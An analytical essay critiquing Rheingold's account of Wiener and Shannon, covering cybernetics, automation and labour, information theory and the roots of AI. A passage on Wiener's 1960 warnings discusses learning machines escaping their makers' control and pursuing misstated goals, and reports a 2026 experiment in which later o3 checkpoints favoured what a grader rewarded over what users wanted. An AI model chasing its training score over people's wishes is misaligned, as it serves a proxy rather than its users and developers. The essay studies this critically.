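Rosenblueth presented these ideas in New York in 1942 at a small meeting sponsored by the Josiah Macy Foundation. The audience included Warren McCulloch, whose model of the nerve cell von Neumann borrowed for EDVAC. Late in 1944, Wiener, von Neumann, McCulloch, Goldstine and others formed a "Teleological Society" to discuss control devices, statistics and the nervous system together. Rheingold writes that von Neumann met Goldstine at one of that year's gatherings and then ran into him at Aberdeen station, but Goldstine remembered the station as their first meeting.

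From 1946 to 1953, the Macy Foundation held ten conferences at which mathematicians and engineers met biologists, psychologists and anthropologists. Rheingold draws on Steve Heims to describe the two stars, von Neumann and Wiener. Von Neumann dressed like a banker and talked too fast for many to follow, while Wiener circled the tables with a cigar, or snored through a talk and then woke to make a penetrating comment.

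Wiener named the subject cybernetics, from the Greek for "steersman", and published *Cybernetics* in 1948. A steersman who sees that he has turned too far moves the rudder back, so steering depends on messages about its own results. Rheingold writes that Wiener regarded the mathematics of control as a general law, like the laws of motion or gravity, and that his intuitions "turned out to be correct". That claims too much, because gravity acts on everything that has mass, while the equations of feedback apply only where someone has shown that a feedback loop exists. Finding the loop in a cell or an economy is usually the hard part. Historians also disagree about how much biology owed to the new sciences. Hong reports that Evelyn Fox Keller thought the information theory and cybernetics that reached molecular biology were almost useless there as theory but gave biologists valuable metaphors,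 including feedback.

### Wiener's refusal, and the warnings Rheingold omits

By the end of 1946, Wiener had decided to do no more research that could lead to weapons. Rheingold reports this decision with respect and quotes Wiener's statement that he would publish nothing that might do damage "in the hands of irresponsible militarists". Wiener made the statement when he refused an aircraft company employee's request for his wartime report on prediction. *The Atlantic Monthly* printed the refusal in January 1947. The predictor had been of no practical use against bombers, but Wiener expected the theory behind it to help engineers design guided missiles.

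Heims begins his introduction to Wiener's *The Human Use of Human Beings* with the opposite view. In 1940, five years before the atomic bomb, the Cambridge mathematician G. H. Hardy called mathematics a "harmless and innocent occupation" and said that nobody had found a warlike purpose for relativity or the theory of numbers. Wiener did not think silence would be enough, however. In a passage from *Cybernetics* reprinted in Radical Notes' *The Dilemma of a Scientist in the Age of Cybernetics*, he wrote that he and his colleagues could only hand their science over to "the world of Belsen and Hiroshima" and could not even choose to suppress it.

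Rheingold's chapter five mentions the scientists' "special responsibilities" for weapons and gives the title of *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950) in passing, but it does not discuss what Wiener thought automatic machines would do in peacetime. The chapter's notes omit that book, Wiener's 1960 article on automation and *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964). The later chapters do not discuss the subject either. In chapter eight, Rheingold says he will not discuss Weizenbaum's moral objections at length, and when he returns to them in chapter fourteen, he leaves Wiener out. He almost certainly knew of Wiener's concern, because the introduction to *Cybernetics*, which he cites, contains the warning about labour.

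### Machines and human labour

Wiener argued in *Cybernetics* that the first industrial revolution had devalued the human arm and that a second would devalue the human brain, at least for its simpler and more routine decisions. Two years later, in *The Human Use of Human Beings*, he predicted an "abrupt and final cessation" of demand for purely repetitive factory labour. He thought farm workers were somewhat safer because land, crops and weather vary so much. He reasoned that an automatic machine is the economic equivalent of a slave, so people who compete with it must accept the terms on which slaves work. This argument applies only to tasks that the machine does as well and more cheaply, and it leaves out the new work that people may find elsewhere.

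Automation did spread quickly. According to Hong, American manufacturing had seven general-purpose digital machines in 1951 and 7,500 ten years later. In the preface to *God and Golem, Inc.*, Wiener wrote that unemployment caused by automation was "no longer conjectural". But American unemployment was only about 5 per cent that year and fell below 4 per cent later in the decade. Wiener was right about which jobs were vulnerable, but he greatly overestimated how fast they would disappear. Manufacturing's share of American jobs shrank over several decades, from roughly three in ten around 1950 to fewer than one in ten, also because of foreign trade and changes in what people buy.

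Wiener's most persistent critic was Arthur Samuel, an IBM engineer. In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel (1981) contrasted a calmer paper that Wiener wrote in 1952 with the "almost paranoid obsession" with automation that he thought Wiener developed afterwards. He called Wiener's fears "largely unjustified" and pointed out that the fully automatic factory had still not arrived. He was right about the factory, but Wiener's alarm did not begin after 1952, since he had published his warning about labour in both 1948 and 1950. Even the hopeful sentence that Samuel quotes from the 1952 paper begins with the condition that people accept "the primacy of man over his means of production".

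The question has returned with AI that does office work. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) examined American payroll records from after ChatGPT's release. Among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, employment had fallen by 13 per cent relative to less exposed work, while employment among older workers in the same occupations had held steady or grown. The losses were concentrated where people used AI to automate tasks rather than to assist workers. This pattern resembles Rheingold's distinction between replacing people and amplifying them, and suggests that the distinction matters for wages as well as for thought. However, payroll records cannot rule out every other cause, and a fall among beginners is far from the sudden end of demand that Wiener predicted.

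### The purpose put into the machine

Wiener's second warning has held up better. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) begins with a program that played checkers. A simple checkers program scores each possible move by adding up factors such as pieces gained and freedom to move, each with a fixed weight. A learning program also reviews past games periodically and changes the weights to match those that went with winning. Wiener reported that after ten to twenty hours of this, the program could beat the man who had written it. He concluded that such machines "most definitely" escape from the completely effective control of their makers, even though nobody designed them to.

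Wiener argued that machines that learn are dangerous because their designers lose a working understanding of how they reach their results. People may eventually be able to understand any machine, but their criticism comes too late if the machine has already finished its task. Being able to switch it off is of little use if they do not know when to do so. He compared them to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who falls because he cannot sense his body's position.

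He also warned about badly stated goals. If the owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum output, unsold bottles may bankrupt him before he learns he should have stopped six months earlier. A machine trained on war games might win "a nominal victory on points" while sacrificing national survival if the rules of the game did not match the country's aims. In W. W. Jacobs's story *The Monkey's Paw*, a man wishes for £200 and gets it as compensation for his son's death. None of these disasters requires a malfunction or ill will. If people cannot intervene in time, Wiener wrote, they had better be sure that the purpose they put into the machine is the one they really desire and "not merely a colorful imitation of it". In a passage of *God and Golem, Inc.* quoted by The Marginalian (2019), he described having to ask "the right questions in advance" of a machine whose workings one does not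 fully understand.

The argument applies directly to Rheingold's mind amplifier, in which a person chooses the problem and judges the answer. Wiener showed how someone can keep both roles and still lose control, by choosing the problem carelessly and judging the answer too late. In *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, an interview with U.S. News & World Report, he said that the danger was essentially "intellectual laziness" about what to leave to such machines, and he did not conclude that people should give them up. The newspapers were less careful, and Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist* reproduces a report on Wiener under the headline "Machines That Think Held Evil".

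Samuel, who wrote the checkers program, replied in *Science* in September 1960. He said that a machine "is not a genie" and has no will, and that nothing comes out of it that was not put in, except when it malfunctions (extract in Today in Science History, *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*). Any intentions it seems to have, he argued, are the programmer's, or "subsidiary intentions" derived from them by rules the programmer specified. To disagree, he wrote, one must either believe in magic or think that human will is an illusion.

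Samuel was right to object to some of Wiener's language. Wiener compared intelligent machines to clever Greek slaves who dominated their Roman masters, which suggests a rebellious will that his argument does not need. Samuel's view also keeps responsibility with the people who write the instructions, who could find and correct the faults in most programs of 1960. But his reply does not address the bottle factory example, in which the machine does exactly what the owner told it to. Samuel almost concedes Wiener's point with the phrase "subsidiary intentions", because a programmer may not foresee what follows from his own rules. Samuel had written the rules by which his program learned, and it still beat him. Creative Computing (1977) rejected the idea that a programmer can accurately predict what a program will do, particularly one that diagnoses its own failures and changes itself in response.

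Present-day AI has moved further from Samuel's picture, because engineers do not write the rules by which a language model answers. In reinforcement learning, one of the main training methods, a grader scores the model's answers and the model is adjusted to score higher. The score is then the purpose put into the machine, and it can differ from what users want. Højmark and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, tested what happens when the two conflict. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from successive stages of one training run and taught each version that its grader would reward one thing while its users or developers wanted another. The later versions more often chose what the grader would reward. The conflict was artificial and the run included no safety training, so the experiment does not show how often a released product behaves this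 way. It does show that training can move a model towards the measure of success and away from the people the measure was supposed to serve, though it does not settle whether the model has a will.

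## Information and the start of artificial intelligence: Shannon

Claude Shannon (1916–2001) grew up in a small town in Michigan, where he and a friend ran a telegraph line between their houses. He took degrees in mathematics and electrical engineering, and in 1936 he went to MIT to operate a mechanical computer. Chapter six of *Tools for Thought*, "Inside Information", follows him from MIT to Bell Laboratories, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T, and then to the conference that launched artificial intelligence.

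### Relays and logic

More than a hundred relays helped to control the MIT machine. A relay is a switch operated by an electric current instead of by hand. Telephone engineers were designing circuits with thousands of relays, work that Guizzo (2003) describes in *The Essential Message* as complicated and tedious. At Michigan, Shannon had learned about George Boole's algebra, in which every statement is either true (1) or false (0). In his 1937 master's thesis, he showed that the same algebra describes relay circuits.

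Two switches in a row pass current only if both are closed, which is AND. Two switches side by side pass current if either is closed, which is OR. A contact that opens when its relay operates gives NOT. Shannon told Liversidge (1987), in *Profile of Claude Shannon*, that engineers already knew these facts but did not write equations with them. The equations let an engineer simplify a circuit on paper. For example, "A and B, or A and C" needs four contacts, but the equivalent "A and either B or C" needs only three.

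Circuits that do logic can also do arithmetic. When a machine adds two binary digits, A and B, the carry digit is 1 only if both are 1, which is A AND B. The sum digit is 1 only if exactly one of them is 1, which is (A OR B) AND NOT (A AND B). A relay can also store a digit if its own contact keeps it supplied with current after the original signal ends. Rheingold explains most of this well, although his table for NOT has a misprint that shows an output of 1 for an input of 1.

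He also writes that nobody knew of the connection until Shannon pointed it out. In fact, Akira Nakashima in Japan and Victor Shestakov in the Soviet Union independently worked out similar methods in the 1930s, though Shannon's version was much more influential in the West.

### The bit and entropy

Rheingold introduces Shannon's measure of information with a guessing game. One player thinks of one of the thirty symbols needed to write English sentences, and the other asks yes-or-no questions, such as whether it comes before L. If each question splits the remaining symbols as evenly as possible, at most 15 are left after the first answer, then 8, 4, 2 and 1. Five questions are always enough, because five answers can distinguish 2⁵ = 32 cases. In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), Shannon gave the example of a teletype machine with 32 symbols, each of which represents exactly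 five bits. His colleague John Tukey suggested the word "bit".

Rheingold treats every yes-or-no decision as one bit, but an answer is worth a full bit only if "yes" and "no" are equally likely. About 12 per cent of the letters in English text are E, so someone who asks "Is it E?" will usually hear "no" and learn little. Shannon's measure gives an outcome of probability *p* an information content of log₂(1/*p*) bits, so that rare outcomes count for more. Entropy is the average over all the outcomes, each weighted by its probability:

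H = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

For a coin that lands heads 90 per cent of the time, the calculation is:

| Outcome | Probability | Information if it happens | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 0.9 | 0.15 bits | 0.14 bits |
| Tails | 0.1 | 3.32 bits | 0.33 bits |
| Entropy | | | 0.47 bits |

Rheingold is wrong to say that Shannon's entropy is the logarithm of the number of possible states. As Carter (2002) proves in *An introduction to information theory and entropy*, this is true only when all the states are equally likely, and otherwise the entropy is lower. A fair coin, for example, has an entropy of 1 bit, while a biased coin has less. Rheingold's version is closer to what Ralph Hartley, another Bell engineer, had proposed in 1928. Shannon credited Hartley with the logarithm and extended the idea to unequal probabilities.

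Engineers can use the extension to work out how far they can compress a message. Suppose someone records tosses of the biased coin in pairs, writing 0 for two heads, 10 for heads then tails, 110 for tails then heads and 111 for two tails. Two heads come up 81 per cent of the time, so the record averages 1.29 digits per pair, or about 0.65 per toss. Coding longer groups brings the average as close to 0.47 as one likes, but no code that preserves every toss can go below that.

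### What a noisy channel can carry

Rheingold writes that a code can carry any message with any degree of certainty over any channel, "no matter how noisy". Liversidge makes much the same claim. Both omit Shannon's condition that the transmission rate must be below the channel's capacity.

Suppose a channel flips 11 per cent of binary digits at random. If the sender transmits each digit three times and the receiver takes the majority, errors fall to about 3.4 per cent, but the message takes three times as long. More repetition reduces errors further but slows the message more. Shannon proved that engineers could do better by coding long blocks of digits together. If they transmit at a rate below the channel's capacity, they can make errors as rare as they like without slowing down further. Above that capacity, Guizzo writes, part of the message is always lost.

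For this kind of channel, the capacity is 1 − H(*p*) bits per digit, where *p* is now the proportion of digits flipped and H(*p*) is the entropy of a coin with that bias. To recover the message, the receiver must in effect also work out which digits the channel flipped, which takes H(*p*) bits of information per digit. When *p* is 11 per cent, H(*p*) is about 0.5, so a thousand digits can carry almost 500 bits. When *p* is 50 per cent, the capacity is zero because the received digits have no connection with the ones sent.

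Rheingold's sentence is true if the sender can wait and the channel has some capacity, however small. He mentions a limit set by the channel but never explains that it is a limit on speed. Shannon's proof also showed only that good codes exist, and engineers did not find practical codes that came close to capacity on noisy channels until the 1990s.

### Meaning, heat and life

Shannon's measure does not depend on what a message means. He wrote that the "semantic aspects of communication are irrelevant to the engineering problem", because a system has to work for any message its users might choose. Carter gives the example of a source that sends the complete text of either *Hamlet* or *Macbeth*, with equal probability. Someone who receives *Hamlet* gains exactly one bit. By this measure, a book with as much information as possible would be a random string of characters.

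Since the nineteenth century, physicists had used a formula of the same form as Shannon's to measure how many ways the molecules of a hot gas might be arranged. Rheingold explains the connection with a pack of cards, saying that a new pack has low entropy because energy went into arranging it. But Shannon's entropy depends on what someone knows about the cards. A well-shuffled pack has an entropy of about 226 bits, which drops to zero for anyone who memorises the order, although no card has moved. In physical units, 226 bits is about 2 × 10⁻²¹ joules per kelvin, far less than the entropy added by warming the pack by a billionth of a degree.

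Information and heat are physically linked. In 1961 Rolf Landauer of IBM argued that erasing a bit must release a minimum amount of heat, about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. Rheingold discusses an earlier form of the idea, Maxwell's demon, an imaginary doorkeeper who sorts fast molecules from slow ones and so seems to reduce entropy without increasing it elsewhere. He credits the physicist Leo Szilard with showing that the demon must produce entropy to get the information it needs. Charles Bennett, also of IBM, argued in 1982 that the unavoidable increase in entropy comes when the demon erases its records. These results do not follow from Shannon's theorems about messages.

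Rheingold makes a much larger claim about biology. The physicist Erwin Schrödinger had suggested that organisms feed on "negative entropy", which Rheingold misquotes as "negative energy". Rheingold says that this nourishment is information, and that Shannon showed how to code it "in molecules, messages, or switching networks". But organisms live on usable energy, most of which comes from sunlight. Shannon's measure does apply to DNA, where each position has one of four chemical letters and so can hold at most two bits. But biologists cannot use the measure to identify which sequences make a working protein, since a random sequence would score highest.

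Shannon kept away from biology even though he knew something about it, having written his doctoral thesis on genetics in 1940. In 1956 he published a one-page warning called "The Bandwagon", which Rheingold quotes and then largely sets aside with the words "Despite Shannon's disclaimer". Noll, in *Claude E. Shannon*, quotes a more specific passage, in which Shannon called information theory "not necessarily relevant" to psychology, economics and other social sciences. Shannon expected some of its ideas to prove useful in other fields, but only after slow work with hypotheses and experiments. Pierce (1973), in *The Early Days of Information Theory*, was harsher about the early enthusiasts, judging most papers published on the subject through 1950 irrelevant to Shannon's work. Shannon's warning counts against Rheingold's claims about life and the universe, which depend mostly on the shared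 word "entropy".

Rheingold tells a story in which Shannon hesitated to use the word "entropy" and von Neumann told him to go ahead because "nobody knows what entropy is", which would give him an advantage in any debate. Rheingold cites no source for it in his notes. The best-known version comes from the engineer Myron Tribus, who published it in 1971 and said he had heard it from Shannon ten years earlier. The story is plausible, since Shannon and von Neumann had met at Princeton in 1940 and von Neumann had used a similar formula in quantum physics, but the wording is a secondhand recollection.

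In another story, Wiener told Robert Fano, an MIT engineering student, in the summer of 1947 that information is entropy. Rheingold appears to have taken this from Jeremy Campbell's *Grammatical Man*. Liversidge, who placed the scene in the offices of Bell Laboratories, asked Shannon about it. Shannon replied that he had not heard of the remark when he began and that Wiener had not been a big influence. The dates support him on the first point. He was writing to Vannevar Bush about a general theory of communication in February 1939, and Guizzo notes that his 1945 report on cryptography already contained the words "information theory". Shannon was less than generous on the second point, since he had acknowledged in his 1948 paper that Wiener's work on prediction had considerably influenced his thinking.

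### Chess, a mouse and Dartmouth

Rheingold calls Shannon's life and ideas "the single most important bridge" from wartime computing to artificial intelligence and personal computing. The evidence for the link to artificial intelligence begins with Shannon's article on chess in *Scientific American* in February 1950.

A typical chess position allows about thirty moves, so a move by each side gives roughly a thousand possibilities, and forty such pairs of moves give 10¹²⁰ variations. Rheingold calls these the possible moves in a typical game, but they are the possible courses of a whole game. A machine that examined a million variations a second would need 10¹¹⁴ seconds, or about 3 × 10¹⁰⁶ years. Rheingold quotes Shannon's figure of "over 10⁹⁵ years", which is true as a lower bound but too low by a factor of about three hundred billion. The error does not affect the argument, since the universe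 is little more than 10¹⁰ years old.

A chess program cannot feasibly search to the end of the game, so Shannon proposed that it look only a few moves ahead. It would score the positions it reaches, much as Samuel's checkers program later did, and assume that each side will choose its best reply. Rheingold blurs the difference between full and limited search, which makes the later success of chess computers harder to understand.

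Shannon also built a mechanical mouse that learned its way through a maze of 25 squares. It explored by trial and error while relays under the floor recorded the direction it last took out of each square. On a second run it followed the recorded directions straight to the goal. Recording one of four directions takes two bits per square, or fifty bits for the whole maze. The machine stored a record of one maze and acquired no general skill, but it could explore again and correct the record if someone moved a wall. Rheingold places the mice mainly in the years around Dartmouth, but Shannon demonstrated a maze-solving machine at a Macy conference in March 1951.

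In a 1953 survey of the field, Shannon asked whether a chess machine could learn from its mistakes, whether a machine could find and repair its own faults, and whether a program could write software to a user's specification. Programs now do the first and the third. Shannon and his colleague Edward Moore made progress on a problem close to the second, how to keep a machine working when its parts fail. If each relay does the wrong thing 10 per cent of the time, a group of four, wired as two parallel pairs with the relays of each pair in series, fails to close only 3.6 per cent of the time and closes wrongly only 2 per cent of the time. Replacing each relay in the group with another such group makes errors rarer still. When Liversidge asked whether the brain uses this method, Shannon said that it must have a great deal of redundancy, but whether it was of this kind was "a much deeper and harder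 question".

According to Rheingold, Shannon hired Marvin Minsky and John McCarthy as temporary assistants in the summer of 1953. Three years later, the three of them and Nathaniel Rochester of IBM organised a summer conference on machine intelligence at Dartmouth College. Their 1955 funding proposal used the phrase "artificial intelligence". Allen Newell and Herbert Simon brought the Logic Theorist, a program they had written with Cliff Shaw to prove theorems from Bertrand Russell and Alfred North Whitehead's *Principia Mathematica*. It usually worked backwards from a theorem, looking for established results from which the theorem would follow. Like a chess program, it relied on rules of thumb.

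Shannon clearly linked the wartime generation with the founders of AI, but it is much harder to show that he was the most important link. Turing had been thinking about chess and learning machines since the 1940s, and the program at Dartmouth that most impressed Rheingold came from outside Shannon's circle. The chapter offers little to connect Shannon with personal computing beyond his teaching of Ivan Sutherland, and Shannon told Liversidge that he found programming "kind of dull".

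### Predicting English

Rheingold barely touches Shannon's analysis of English, the part of Shannon's work most relevant to present-day AI. He says that Shannon began serious work on it in the 1960s, but the main papers date from 1948 and 1951.

In 1948 Shannon randomly generated imitations of English. He began with letters picked at random, then gave each letter its normal frequency, and then made each letter depend on the one or two before it. To do this by hand, he took a letter from a book, opened the book elsewhere, read on until he found the same letter and wrote down the one that followed it. When he did the same with words, the result included "attack on an English writer that the character of this". He noticed that the samples resembled ordinary English over stretches about twice as long as those used to construct them.

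In 1951 Shannon measured how well people predict text. A subject who had seen the start of a passage guessed the next letter until she got it right. In one trial, her first guess was right for 79 of 102 symbols. An identical twin who always made the same guesses could reconstruct the passage from the number of guesses for each symbol. Most of those numbers are 1, so the list compresses well, and predicting text well is therefore equivalent to compressing it well. Random text made from 26 letters and a space has 4.75 bits per symbol. Shannon estimated that English has between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per symbol for a reader who has seen the previous hundred letters.

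Developers of language models use the same measure in the first and largest stage of training. The model gives a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word, and its error is log₂(1/*p*), where *p* is the probability it gave to the one that came next. The error is 1 bit for a probability of one half and 6.6 bits for a probability of one in a hundred. Training adjusts the model to reduce the average error. Carter includes a proof that wrong probabilities always give a higher average error than the true ones. For instance, someone who takes the biased coin for a fair one has an average error of 1 bit per toss instead of 0.47. The lowest possible average error is the entropy of the text.

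Shannon supplied the measure but no way of building a good predictor. His method needs a count for every combination of words, and a vocabulary of 50,000 words has 125 trillion possible sequences of three. Neural networks avoid storing all these counts by learning patterns that also apply to sequences that were not in their training text. Shannon wanted to know how much of English is redundant, and did not suggest that a machine might become intelligent by predicting text. He could ignore meaning when sending a message, but meaning helps in predicting one, just as following the plot of a detective story helps a reader guess the name at the end. This connection with modern AI is stronger than any in Rheingold's chapter, although it comes from a formula and Shannon did not plan it.

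### Shannon's views on thinking machines

Rheingold contrasts Shannon, who suspected that software might one day simulate parts of human thought, with Minsky and McCarthy, who were "blatant believers". Two years after the book appeared, Shannon sounded like a believer himself. He told Liversidge that he was not depressed by the progress of chess computers because "I have always been on the machines' side". His wife Betty added that some people got very angry when he said so.

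Shannon considered people to be very complex machines and saw no limit to what machines could do. He could easily imagine having a robot as a friend, and he pictured a time when people would be to robots "as dogs are to humans". He did not know whether machines would replace people, but thought that within a century or so they might do almost everything better. He offered these remarks as guesses and did not argue for them. They do not fit Rheingold's view that the patriarchs were all trying to build a "mental lever". Shannon also expected machines to master factory work of all kinds first and "the highly intellectual stuff" later, but computers now write essays and programs while robots still cannot do many simple manual jobs.
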